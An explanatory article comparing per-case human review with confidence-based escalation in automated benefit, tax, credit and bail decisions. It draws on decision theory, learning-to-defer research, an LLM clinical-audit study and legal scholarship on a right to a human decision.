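# Mandatory human oversight and calibrated escalation in high-stakes automated decisions

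## Per-case review and calibrated escalation: the basic ideas

Human oversight of automated decisions is the role people keep when a computer system makes or prepares a decision about someone, such as whether to grant a loan, dismiss a worker, pay a benefit or authorise a treatment. Lawmakers in many countries require it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other official documents that call for it in the public sector alone. The two competing designs are per-case review, in which a person looks at every case, and calibrated escalation, in which the system decides the cases where it is reliably confident and sends the rest to people.

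Consider an application for housing benefit. The applicant works irregular shifts in a warehouse, and the income on her form is lower than the income in the tax records. A computer system compares the two, arrives at a refusal and attaches a confidence score of 83%. Such a score, in the definition of the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), is a statistical measure of how certain a model is of its output. (The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, is the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions.)

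In *per-case review*, a person examines every decision before it takes effect. In one benefit office, for example, an official must approve every result before a letter goes out. The official might see a proposed refusal, telephone the applicant, learn that the tax records still include a job she left in March, and grant the benefit. Or the official might click "approve" after twenty seconds and go on to the next file. Straightforward cases need approval too, so an applicant with a steady salary and tidy papers waits in the same queue.

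Another office uses *calibrated escalation*, in which the machine decides a case alone unless its confidence falls below a set limit, here 90%. It is 99% confident in granting the neighbour's application, so the letter goes out the same afternoon without an official opening the file. It is only 83% confident in refusing the warehouse worker's application, so her file goes to an official, who has more time for it because the neighbour's wasn't sent for review. If the machine had been 97% confident in refusing her, that letter would have gone out too, and nobody in the office would have learned about the job she left in March.

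The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a welfare system should detect that income records conflict with the declared income and refer the file to a person. The EDPS uses the example to warn that systems often cannot assess the limits of their own abilities, and that even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built in a way to hand the case over.

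### Calibration

The second office depends on the score. A score is *calibrated* when it matches how often the machine is right. For example, the machine should decide about 90% of the cases scored at 90% correctly. In symbols, P(correct | score = s) = s for every score s. The table below uses invented figures for 1,000 benefit decisions by two machines that give the same scores. To fill in such a table, an office has to know the right answer in each case, so in practice experienced officials work through the files from scratch.

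| Confidence score | Cases | Correct, machine A | Correct, machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 400 | 396 (99%) | 372 (93%) |
| 90% | 300 | 270 (90%) | 240 (80%) |
| 75% | 200 | 150 (75%) | 130 (65%) |
| 60% | 100 | 60 (60%) | 55 (55%) |

Machine A is calibrated, while Machine B is overconfident. Machine B gives its 400 most confident decisions a score of 99%, which implies four errors, but it gets 28 wrong.

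Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that gave every application a score of 80% and got 80% of them right would be perfectly calibrated, but useless for sorting applications because every score would be the same. A model that is calibrated in one setting also may not be calibrated in another. *GLiDE* (2026), which describes a fast decision model with calibrated scores, ties the meaning of a score to the population the model is used on. Scores that were well calibrated for last year's applicants may be poorly calibrated after a change in the rent rules.

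### Thresholds, triggers and audit samples

The *threshold* is the confidence level below which a case goes to a person. The *automated share*, which the technical literature calls coverage, is the fraction of cases that the machine decides alone. With a threshold of 90%, both machines in the table decide 700 of the 1,000 cases alone, an automated share of 70%. Machine A gets 34 of those 700 wrong (just under 5%), and Machine B gets 88 wrong (nearly 13%). If the office raises the threshold to 99%, the automated share falls to 40% and the error rates fall to 1% for Machine A and 7% for Machine B. A manager who saw only the scores could not tell the two machines apart.

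The idea is older than modern AI. *READY or Not* (2026), on the deployment of AI agents in companies, traces it to the computer scientist C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to answer. It is also used far from public administration. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra, where a result below the threshold can stay on file as a weak candidate for an expert to handle. A benefit office must likewise decide whether the official who receives an escalated file sees the machine's tentative refusal.

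It also matters whether the organisation or the model decides when to defer. *GLiDE* distinguishes a threshold, which the organisation applies after the model has answered, from an "I don't know" option, which the model learns to choose in training. The organisation can change a threshold without retraining the model, but it can also do so for bad reasons, such as a backlog.

A *trigger* is a rule that sends a case to a person. It may be based on a low confidence score, an unusual input, the serious harm an error would cause, or an *adverse decision*, meaning one that goes against the person concerned, such as a refusal, sanction or dismissal. The last two can apply even when the system is confident. For example, an office may send an official every refusal likely to make a family lose its home, even when the confidence score is 99.9%.

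German tax offices already use triggers to send cases to officials. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, notes that German tax and social-benefit law permits fully automated decisions unless something in the case calls for an official to handle it. The finance ministry of Baden-Württemberg, replying to a parliamentary motion by Hoffmann and Weber (2026) in *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung*, reported that 18% of income-tax cases were automated in 2025. The ministry uses a risk-management system without AI to check for reasons to involve an official, so escalation does not depend on an AI model's confidence score. Since May 2025, North Rhine-Westphalia has used an AI tool to select returns that need no checking and pass them automatically, with the aim of freeing staff for complicated ones, according to Gestaltende Steuerberatung's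 *KI in der Steuerveranlagung* (2026).

None of these rules catches mistakes the machine makes with high confidence, like the 97% refusal of the warehouse worker. To find them, an office needs an *audit sample*, a random selection of the cases the machine decided alone, which people then review in full. The German Fiscal Code, in the English translation on juris, similarly requires tax authorities that use a risk-management system to have officials fully review a sufficient number of randomly selected cases, in addition to those the system flags and those officials select themselves. The authorities must also check regularly that the system works as intended. The EDPS checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example of a sampling rate and calls for both favourable and unfavourable outcomes in the sample. At that rate, the office with 700 automated decisions would review 70 and find, on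 average, three or four errors if it used machine A and about nine if it used machine B. Chance could hide that difference in any one batch, so the office would need to combine results from multiple batches before drawing firm conclusions.

### Automation bias and meaningful involvement

The official who clicks "approve" after twenty seconds may be overworked, or may simply trust the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Green, drawing on earlier psychological research, distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In the first, people follow wrong advice despite having evidence against it, as when the official approves the refusal with the applicant's payslips in the file. In the second, they fail to act because no alert appeared, as when the machine misses the old job and the official doesn't look for one. Office routine can encourage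 this bias. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the EDPS checklist, observes that a reviewer who disagrees with the system may have to give a longer justification than one who agrees.

In data-protection law, a *solely automated decision* is one reached without *meaningful human involvement*, and the British *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* now uses this definition. If an official's approval is a formality, the decision is still legally considered solely automated. Green found no precise definition of "meaningful" in the documents that use the word, but three elements come up in them. The reviewer must understand how the system reaches its output, weigh the other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result.

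### Four kinds of legal duty

Laws that call for human involvement use similar wording for quite different requirements. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) sort them by what happens when the person does nothing. The person is a "gate" if no decision can be issued until they act, and a "switch" if the decision is issued anyway and they can only stop or change it. The official in the first benefit office is a gate for every file. In the second office, the official is a gate for the escalated files and at most a switch for the others.

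A law may require *a person in each decision*. Canada's federal directive on automated decision-making, as Green quotes it, requires a human to make the final decision when the impact is high or very high. Departments determine the impact level with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, and higher levels require more human involvement. Baum and Laux note that many people read Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, as a similar requirement, although the article has exceptions.

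Requiring *a person in each adverse decision* is a narrower demand. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a system that ranks households for humanitarian aid under a rule its developers adopted: the system may queue cases for people but "may not reject anyone on its own". As the legal basis, they cite the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential assistance. The reason for the rule is that some errors cause the aid agency a wasted trip, while others leave a person without aid. A law with this rule would let the second benefit office grant the neighbour's claim automatically but would send every refusal to an official, whatever the score.

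Under a duty to provide *a person on request afterwards*, the automated decision takes effect and the applicant can have someone reconsider it. Green found this right, *human review on request*, in twelve of the laws and bills on solely automated decisions. Britain has moved towards it. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the country's data-protection regulator describes the change as one from prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The applicant has to start this kind of review, so someone who does not know that the tax records are out of date may never ask for one.

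The remaining demand is for *people who monitor the system as a whole*. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal study of penalties and oversight, reads Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring that a human be able to override a high-risk system, but not that one be present in each case. For uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, the duty applies from 2 December 2027. Monitoring can mean watching decisions as they happen or reviewing the logs every week, and Baum and Laux stress the importance of timing. Only a person who can step in before a decision takes effect can change it. A weekly review improves later decisions but does not change the refusal the warehouse worker received.

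Several of these duties can apply to one decision. A bank that automates credit decisions in the EU may have to satisfy both the GDPR and the AI Act. Having a well-staffed monitoring team does not by itself involve a person in each decision.

### What the dispute is about

An office that uses confidence scores only to decide how long officials spend on each file, perhaps an hour on doubtful ones and two minutes on easy ones, still has per-case review, because an official decides every case. The argument for calibrated escalation is that it can replace per-case review. Decisions in confident cases take effect without anyone checking them first, and the people concerned are protected at least as well because reviewers concentrate on the cases the machine is likely to get wrong.

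A legal duty may forbid replacing per-case review with escalation, limit it, or allow it. A duty to involve a person in every decision forbids it on its face, while a duty that covers only adverse decisions limits it to favourable ones. Duties to review decisions on request or to monitor the system let the machine decide first, though they add work around the decision. Whether escalation protects people better is a separate question, since a design that makes fewer errors than per-case review could still be unlawful, and one that satisfies every statute could make more.

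One view is that escalation is a better safeguard than reviewing every case, since a person who must approve everything ends up examining very little. Another is that a bank or benefit office owes people a human decision however accurate the machine may be. Green cites Reuben Binns for a limited version of this second view, in which justice to the individual requires human judgment wherever a decision depends on ethics and context. Green also cites Aziz Huq, who raises doubts about any general right to a human decision.

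The third view is that reviewers and triggers are not enough without institutional controls. Green proposes that an agency justify in writing its use of an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved that justification. In *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, Clyde (2021) places the burden on the executives and engineers who design the review process, because the reviewers have so little power over it.

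## The case for automating confident cases and escalating the rest

Supporters of calibrated escalation argue that it makes better use of reviewers' limited time. Officials who review every file spend most of their time on files the machine has already decided correctly. If the machine's errors cluster among cases with low confidence scores, the same officials can correct more of them by reviewing only those cases. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, explains that the model also becomes more accurate on the cases it keeps. However, it then decides a smaller share of cases, as with the two machines in the benefit example.

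Hendrickx and colleagues say a model should decline to decide when a case is ambiguous or novel. In an ambiguous case, two applicants may fill in the benefit form identically but have different entitlements, because the form omits a fact that matters. More training data won't resolve that ambiguity. A novel case is unlike anything in the training data. For example, an applicant may be paid in a way that no earlier applicant was. Many common models learn only the line between granting and refusing. Their scores can reveal ambiguity but not novelty, so an office needs a separate check for unfamiliar cases.

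### Chow's rule and the threshold

The rule for setting a threshold comes from research on machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated the recognition of smudged and badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns a loss to the consequences of each action the machine might take, and the best machine is the one with the lowest expected loss.

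*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in modern notation. A correct answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1, and declining to answer has a loss of c. If the most likely answer has probability p of being right, giving it has an expected loss of 1 − p. The machine should therefore decline whenever p is at or below 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the limit is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the limit the true probability falls, so a machine with a limit of 0.8 answers whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

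In a benefit office, declining to answer means handing the file to an official, which has two costs. The official's time costs money, and the official may also get the case wrong. Let C be the cost of a wrong decision, R the cost of a review and h the reviewer's error rate. Leaving the case to the machine costs (1 − p)·C on average, and sending it to the official costs R + h·C. The office should escalate when

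(1 − p)·C > R + h·C

Dividing by C and rearranging gives the threshold:

p < 1 − h − R/C

This is Chow's rule with c = h + R/C. Suppose that a wrong decision costs €2,000, a review costs €40 and officials get 5% of cases wrong. The confidence threshold is then 1 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.93. At 83% confidence, automatically refusing the warehouse worker's claim has an expected error cost of €340, compared with €140 for a review, including the official's possible errors, so her file goes to an official. At 97% confidence, the expected error cost of automatic refusal falls to €60, so the system issues the refusal without review.

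If a wrong decision costs €10,000, the threshold rises only to 0.946. The next table gives the thresholds for more accurate reviewers and higher stakes, with a review still costing €40.

| Cost of an error | Reviewers wrong in 5% of cases | Reviewers wrong in 1% | Reviewers never wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2,000 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| €10,000 | 0.946 | 0.986 | 0.996 |
| €100,000 | 0.9496 | 0.9896 | 0.9996 |

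Within each column, the threshold approaches 1 − h but never passes it. Higher stakes increase the harm from the machine's errors and the official's errors in the same proportion, so they reduce only the relative cost of the official's time. This conflicts with the legal intuition behind rules such as Canada's, which reserve high-impact decisions for people. On Chow's reasoning, high impact justifies a review only if the reviewer is more likely than the machine to be right.

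The formula gives two reasons to automate. In the €2,000 example, when the machine's confidence is between 0.93 and 0.95, the official is slightly more accurate, but a review costs more than the improvement is worth. Above 0.95, the official is less accurate than the machine, so a review would add errors even if it were free. An applicant has much more reason to accept the second argument, which is about protecting applicants from errors, than the first, which is about saving money.

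The value of C is also open to dispute. An office that counts only its own expenses, such as handling appeals, might put an error at €400. The threshold then drops to 0.85, although the refused family loses just as much. The mathematics does not prevent this. An office could also set separate values for wrongful refusals and wrongful grants, which would give each kind of decision its own threshold.

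Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) shows that the error rate can be calculated from how often the machine declines at each threshold. In the benefit example, the scores of Machine A, which is calibrated, imply 34 errors in the 700 cases it decided alone, and it made exactly 34. With scores like these, an office can predict the number of errors at any threshold without reviewing any cases. If the scores are wrong, the prediction fails, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and declined cases.

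### Learning where people do better

An official may be excellent at noticing an outdated job record and poor at adding up twelve months of irregular pay, but using a single figure for h assumes equal reliability on every file. A family of methods called *learning to defer* trains the trigger on such differences. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces the approach to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) notes that Chow's rule is the special case in which every handover carries the same penalty.

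The ideal rule in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) is to defer a case when the model is no more likely than the expert to get it right. Adding a charge for the expert's time gives the threshold formula again, with a separate h for each case. Suppose officials are right 99.9% of the time about applicants who have recently changed jobs. At €2,000 per error, the threshold for those applicants is 0.979, so the warehouse worker's 97% refusal now goes to an official. If officials are right only 80% of the time about irregular pay, the threshold for those cases is 0.78, and a refusal at 83% remains automated.

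To train such a system, developers need cases with both the correct answer and the expert's decision. Mozannar and Sontag add one output, "defer", to the model's usual answers. Training penalizes the model for putting too little weight on the correct answer and, if the expert was right, for putting too little weight on "defer". If the expert was wrong, only the first penalty applies, so the model has to learn the answer. They prove that the model with the lowest possible expected penalty follows the ideal rule.

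A simpler method would train the model alone, estimate how often the expert is right and compare that estimate with the model's confidence. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example in which this fails. The data contain a large group of cases, on which the expert is perfect, and a smaller group. The model can only separate cases with a straight line. If it is trained alone, its line is fitted to both groups and is likely to separate neither correctly. If it is trained together with the trigger, its line is fitted to the smaller group and the large group goes to the expert, so the combination can do far better than the simpler method.

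Mozannar and Sontag expect joint training to help most where data are scarce or the model is simple, so it may matter less as models improve. People can still add information that the model lacks, for example by telephoning the applicant. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) observes that such information may let an expert outperform even the best possible classifier working from the recorded data. With several experts, the system can also choose among them, for example by sending a self-employed applicant's file to the official who knows self-employment best.

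All of this depends on a good record of what people decide and whether they were right. Benefit offices rarely have one, since they seldom learn the correct answer in cases nobody appealed. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* proposes choosing which cases to show the expert so that the system learns where the expert errs from as few examples as possible. The experimental support also comes from outside public administration. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on image collections, offensive-language detection and chest X-rays, and the experts in the X-ray test were simulated.

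### Choosing the cheapest oversight that meets a target

Many managers would find it easier to name an acceptable error rate than to put a price on a wrongful refusal. *READY or Not*, whose authors work mainly at the company Scale AI, starts from such a target. The organisation states how reliable the whole arrangement of machine and reviewers must be, and the READY method looks for the cheapest oversight policy that achieves it. For a simple threshold, reliability is

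(automated share × accuracy on automated cases) + (reviewed share × reviewers' success rate)

If every review costs the same, the cheapest policy that meets the target is the one that sends the fewest cases to people. The organisation picks the threshold on one set of cases, then tests it unchanged on another. The lower end of the confidence interval on the second set, not just the average, must meet the target, because a threshold chosen for its good results on one set of cases may have done well there by chance.

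The researchers tried this on 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the system read an intensive-care patient's record and decided whether the patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence, and audits that fell below a set threshold went to a clinician. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence separated its correct answers from its errors more sharply, so fewer correct answers went to review. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to the ability to rank cases by risk (correlation −0.12), so an office that buys the most accurate system may get one that is poor at selecting cases for review.

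The policy failed for two other systems. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to people and scored just above the target on the new cases, but its margin was too small to pass the statistical test. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the requirement during selection sent all of its cases to people.

The researchers assumed that clinicians would resolve 90% of escalated cases correctly, then calculated how far that figure could fall before each policy failed. Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify if they were right 67.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4's would need 80.5%. No policy in the study could exceed 90% reliability, because the systems never reached that accuracy on the cases they kept. This is another form of the threshold formula's 1 − h limit.

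Under the same assumption, reviewing every case would produce 90% reliability, compared with an estimated 85.6% for Sonnet 5 with 29.6% of cases reviewed. The study therefore supports the claim that escalation saves labour at an accepted error rate, but not that it protects people better than full review. The accepted error rate is also high for a decision about someone's home or treatment. At a target of 85%, every system sent more than 90% of cases to people, partly because the researchers required five extra percentage points when choosing a threshold, which raised the requirement to the 90% ceiling.

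### What a fixed number of reviewer hours can achieve

To show that escalation protects people better, its supporters need the further premise that officials review more carefully when they have fewer files. An example with invented figures shows how much this premise can affect the outcome. An office has 100,000 cases a year and 10,000 hours of reviewer time. The machine is confident in 80,000 cases and wrong in 1% of them. It is not confident in the other 20,000 and is wrong in 16% of those. Without review, 4,000 people receive a wrong decision.

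With 10,000 hours for review, the office could spend six minutes on every file, or thirty minutes on each doubtful file and none on the others. A six-minute review catches 25% of the machine's errors and wrongly reverses 0.5% of its correct results. A thirty-minute review catches 60% of errors but wrongly reverses 1% of correct results, because an official who looks harder also finds more reasons to disagree.

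| Errors remaining | 80,000 confident cases | 20,000 doubtful cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 800 | 3,200 | 4,000 |
| Six minutes on every file | 996 | 2,484 | 3,480 |
| Thirty minutes on doubtful files only | 800 | 1,448 | 2,248 |

Escalation leaves 1,232 fewer errors for the same number of hours. Most of the difference comes from the doubtful cases, where escalation gives officials time to find the errors. The rest comes from the confident cases, where the short review corrects 200 of the machine's 800 errors but introduces 396 new ones among the 79,200 correct decisions.

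Escalation leaves those 200 people worse off. Per-case review would have corrected their decisions, but under escalation nobody reviews them. Total errors still fall because a larger number of other people avoid an error.

The result depends on four assumptions, which the next table changes.

| Assumption changed | Errors under per-case review | Errors under escalation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,480 | 2,248 |
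| Confidence scores carry no information (4% errors in both groups) | 3,480 | 3,712 |
| Thirty-minute reviews are no better than six-minute ones | 3,480 | 3,284 |
| Officials never reverse a correct result | 3,000 | 2,080 |
| The office has 50,000 hours, enough for thirty minutes on every file | 2,560 | 2,248 |
| The office has 50,000 hours and officials never reverse a correct result | 1,600 | 2,080 |

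The most important assumption is that errors are concentrated in the low-confidence cases. In the original example, the doubtful fifth of the cases contains four-fifths of the errors. Escalation keeps its advantage as long as that fifth contains at least about 30% of them. Below that level, reviewers spend thirty careful minutes on files that are little or no worse than average, while most of the errors take effect unseen. Whether real triggers sort cases this well is an empirical question.

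Even if longer reviews were no better than six-minute ones, escalation would still result in 196 fewer errors than reviewing every case, because officials would no longer overturn correct decisions in the confident group. Reviewing every case could match escalation if officials found about 56% of errors in six minutes instead of 25%. The example is not evidence that real officials perform at either level.

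The last two rows assume five times the staff, enough to give every file thirty minutes. Escalation would still leave fewer errors if officials made wrongful reversals at a rate of 1%, because reviewing the confident cases would add more errors than it corrected. If officials never made that mistake, full review would leave 480 fewer errors than escalation. An opponent of escalation can therefore accept the arithmetic and still argue that the office should hire more officials and train them better. In this example, that would require another 40,000 staff hours a year, and supporters of escalation would ask whether any government is likely to pay for them.

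The example also includes no time for an audit sample. Checking 1% of the confident cases for thirty minutes each would take 400 hours. If those hours came from the time for reviewing doubtful files, 800 of those files would go unreviewed and about 70 more errors would remain. The audit is worth this small increase in errors, because without it the office could not know that the error rate among its confident cases was 1%.

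### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Fewer errors would not be enough to justify automation if everyone had a right to a decision by a person. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) argues that no general right of this kind has a sound basis. He considers state decisions that grant benefits or impose coercion, and assumes many cases and enough past data for useful predictions, as in welfare and bail. People design every such system and choose its training data, so a right to some human involvement would always be satisfied. Huq reasons that a meaningful right must therefore require a person to step in after the machine has classified the individual.

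Huq tests the argument on a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil that is much like the warehouse worker's. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. The case seems to show why people need a human decision, and Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to one.

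The most obvious argument for automation is accuracy. American courts require a procedure to keep errors at an acceptable level across many cases, but they have been reluctant to recognise an individual's right to a correct result. Huq argues that by this standard machines will often do better than the people they replace. For example, one study of domestic-violence arraignments estimated that machine-led decisions could halve repeat offending among released defendants, from 20% to 10%. Huq acknowledges that other researchers doubt whether anyone can predict violence by a particular individual. Huq is also troubled by errors that fall more heavily on one race or sex, but returning to officials who make more errors would not cure the inequality.

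The second ground is the individual's interest in taking part. One version holds that participation has value even if it changes nothing. Huq replies that the law rarely protects participation for its own sake, and that a hurried official who judges a claimant's life face to face may offend her dignity more than a machine would. The other version holds that people can supply reasons and facts the machine lacks, as Taylor could have done. Huq answers that a human check on every result will also overturn correct ones, and cites research in which probation officers who overrode a risk tool made its predictions less accurate. After the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply. Most of this evidence comes from criminal justice, where officials predict future conduct, so it is less relevant to an official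 who checks whether a tax record is out of date.

Huq doubts even a narrower design that resembles calibrated escalation, in which only people refused by a small margin could appeal to a person. One objection is that who appeals will depend more on wealth and education than on the merits. Huq imagines an undeserving "Elizabeth Taylor" who appeals alongside Catherine and wins, taking a benefit that a needy person could have had. Escalation by confidence score avoids part of this problem because the system selects the files, so nobody has to ask. Huq also argues that many legal rules specify in advance which facts matter, which leaves an applicant with nothing new to add. That argument doesn't fit the warehouse worker, because the machine applied a fixed income limit to the wrong income. For mistakes like hers, Huq would improve the data and audit the system, which helps later applicants more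 than it helps her.

A third possible ground is that a machine decides without reasons or without treating people as individuals. Huq observes that many official acts come without stated reasons, including the Supreme Court's refusals to hear an appeal. A machine's designers also build reasons into it when they choose its aims and data. A machine can use evidence about the individual, and human officials rely on generalisations too. Huq concedes that statistics about a group, though they may be enough to predict what someone will do, are a weaker basis for blaming someone for a past act, because punishment based on them gives people less reason to behave well.

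The last ground is that human decisions benefit society as a whole. They slow down the use of state power, guard against excessive faith in machines and allow legal rules to develop. Huq accepts these benefits but thinks governments can secure them more reliably by other means, such as frequent audits. Machine learning may also concentrate power in the state and large companies, but Huq thinks it unrealistic to expect scattered individuals to correct that imbalance by asserting a personal right. Defenders of human decisions reply that the state can owe a person something that audits and lower error rates do not provide.

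Supporters of calibrated escalation need Huq's claim that human review adds errors to be true of the confident cases but false of the doubtful ones. This is so in the invented example, where the short review raises errors among confident cases from 800 to 996 and the long review cuts errors among doubtful cases from 3,200 to 1,448. If review also added errors among the doubtful cases, Huq's reasoning would favour a better machine with no escalation.

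Instead of a right to a human decision, Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. "Well-calibrated" has a broader meaning here than in statistics. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the usual industry standards, and Huq also wants the right to cover due process, privacy and equality. A system that is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence could still violate the right.

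Huq also argues that machines should not make decisions with an ethical component, and should not be used where past data are too thin or where nobody can measure what the system is meant to predict. Critics have raised the last objection to tools that rate teachers. A confidence score cannot reveal any of these problems. For example, a model trained on a poor measure of good teaching can predict that measure very accurately. An office would therefore have to exclude such decisions before choosing a confidence threshold.

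## The case for a human decision whatever the machine's accuracy

Suppose audits confirm that the benefit office's system gets only 1% of its confident decisions wrong, and that officials would do worse. With 80,000 such decisions a year, 800 people still receive a wrong decision that no official has looked at. Several philosophers and legal scholars argue that the office may owe these people a human judgment, and some of their arguments also apply to the 79,200 people whose decisions were correct.

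Cox (2026), a legal scholar at Fordham University, calls the two sides humanists and machinists. Machinists argue that any principle a humanist appeals to supports only a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Cox calls this the Better Decision Argument. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) draws the same conclusion from Huq's article and adds that the public's preference for human decisions may fade with time. Humanists therefore have to identify something a person can give the applicant that a more accurate machine cannot.

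### Individual justice

A machine that learns from past cases gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded data, which is a strength if the goal is consistency. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, distinguishes consistency from individual justice, the idea that each case must be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice. A person can notice a relevant fact that no category in the data captures, while the machine may give a wrong result with high confidence for the applicant that fact concerns.

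*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a book on fairness in machine learning, describes a computer system that assessed people with illnesses for a state-provided carer. The system had a field for foot problems. An assessor who visited one applicant entered that there were none, because the applicant was an amputee. The assessor knew about the amputation but had no place on the form to record it, so having a person present isn't enough to ensure that a decision takes such facts into account.

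A calibrated confidence score gives no protection here. Suppose 100 applicants have identical records, but three of them have a decisive fact that the form omits. The machine refuses all 100 with 97% confidence and is perfectly calibrated, since 97 of the refusals are right. But all 100 have the same score, so no threshold can send the three to an official without sending the other 97 too. With the earlier example's figures (€40 for a review, €2,000 for an error and officials who get 5% of cases wrong), reviewing all 100 would cost €14,000, while leaving the three errors uncorrected would cost €6,000. On the individual-justice view, the three still have a complaint despite the lower cost, because nobody considered their circumstances.

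Defenders of automated decisions reply that officials generalise too. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees using a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. If so, a defendant who insists on a judge may get little more individual attention than a machine would give. This finding weakens the case for a human decision but does not defeat it, because a tree can match nearly all of a judge's decisions and still miss the rare one in which the judge responded to something unusual. The same study gives reasons to preserve that discretion, since people may want a judge to follow a rule in most cases but override it when the data are wrong or the case is odd, and they may value individualised justice on moral grounds.

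Binns raises the difficulty that individual justice itself becomes unequal if human judgment reaches some people and not others. Calibrated escalation rations human judgment on purpose. The warehouse worker gets a hearing at 83% confidence but not at 97%, although her circumstances are the same. Supporters can answer that attention should go where it is most likely to change the result. That is a good argument for reducing total errors, but it doesn't justify to her why a high score should deny her a hearing.

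Human review on request would let an applicant who was refused a benefit explain that she left her job in March. This satisfies individual justice if she knows that the tax records are the problem and the office can undo the refusal. Review on request comes too late for a family that has already lost its home, so when a decision could cause irreversible harm, a person should consider the case before it takes effect. Favourable decisions raise little difficulty, because an applicant who gets everything she asked for has nothing left to explain. Someone who is awarded €200 a month but is entitled to €450 still has a case to make, even if the system records the award as a grant.

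### The right to be an exception

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) turns a similar concern into a legal right. Every rule fits some people badly, and nobody knows in advance which ones, because a decision-maker who knew would correct the rule. Accuracy is an average, so it can't show that the rule suits a particular person. Cen and Raghavan therefore reverse the usual presumption that the rule fits. When a decision could do serious harm, the decision-maker must presume that the person is an exception, and may inflict the harm only after taking enough care to rule that out.

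One argument for requiring a human decision, however accurate the machine, draws on American sentencing law. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the offence. In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), it extended this principle to life-without-parole sentences for juveniles.

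Cen and Raghavan assess a decision by its individualization, uncertainty and possible harm. Individualization is the amount of relevant information about the person that the rule takes into account. Uncertainty is what remains unknown, and the possible harm determines how much uncertainty is acceptable. More individualization can increase uncertainty. If a medical model compares each patient with similar past patients, every added detail leaves fewer patients who match, and so less evidence for the prediction.

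Some uncertainty remains however much information the decision-maker has. Cen and Raghavan imagine an official who must decide whether to confine a newborn for life because the child might one day commit murder. Even a rule that used everything knowable at birth couldn't justify the confinement. An official can resolve the doubt about the warehouse worker's income with a telephone call, but nobody can find out today whether a defendant will return to court next month. A judge who receives an escalated bail case may therefore have no more information than the machine used. When too much uncertainty remains, Cen and Raghavan favour the less harmful outcome, which in a bail case is release.

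This preference leads to a different threshold from Chow's. Cen and Raghavan leave the measurement of harm to other work, but a simple calculation illustrates the logic. Let p be the probability that a refusal is correct, and suppose that a wrongful refusal does k times as much harm as a wrongful grant. Refusing has an expected harm of (1 − p)·k and granting has an expected harm of p, so the office should refuse only when

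p > k/(k + 1)

If k is 19, the office needs 95% certainty to refuse a claim, and if k is 99, it needs 99%. Chow's threshold stopped at 1 − h because the alternative was a fallible official. Here the alternative is granting the claim, so the required certainty keeps rising with the harm. The drawback is that the office grants more claims to people who aren't entitled to them.

For Cen and Raghavan, high confidence alone would not be enough. A machine that uses two facts about each applicant can be as well calibrated as one that uses forty, and both may assign 97% confidence to a refusal. A correct result isn't enough either. If a court sentenced people by tossing a coin, some would get the right sentence, but the court would have violated the rights of everyone it sentenced. A careful decision can turn out to be wrong without violating anyone's rights.

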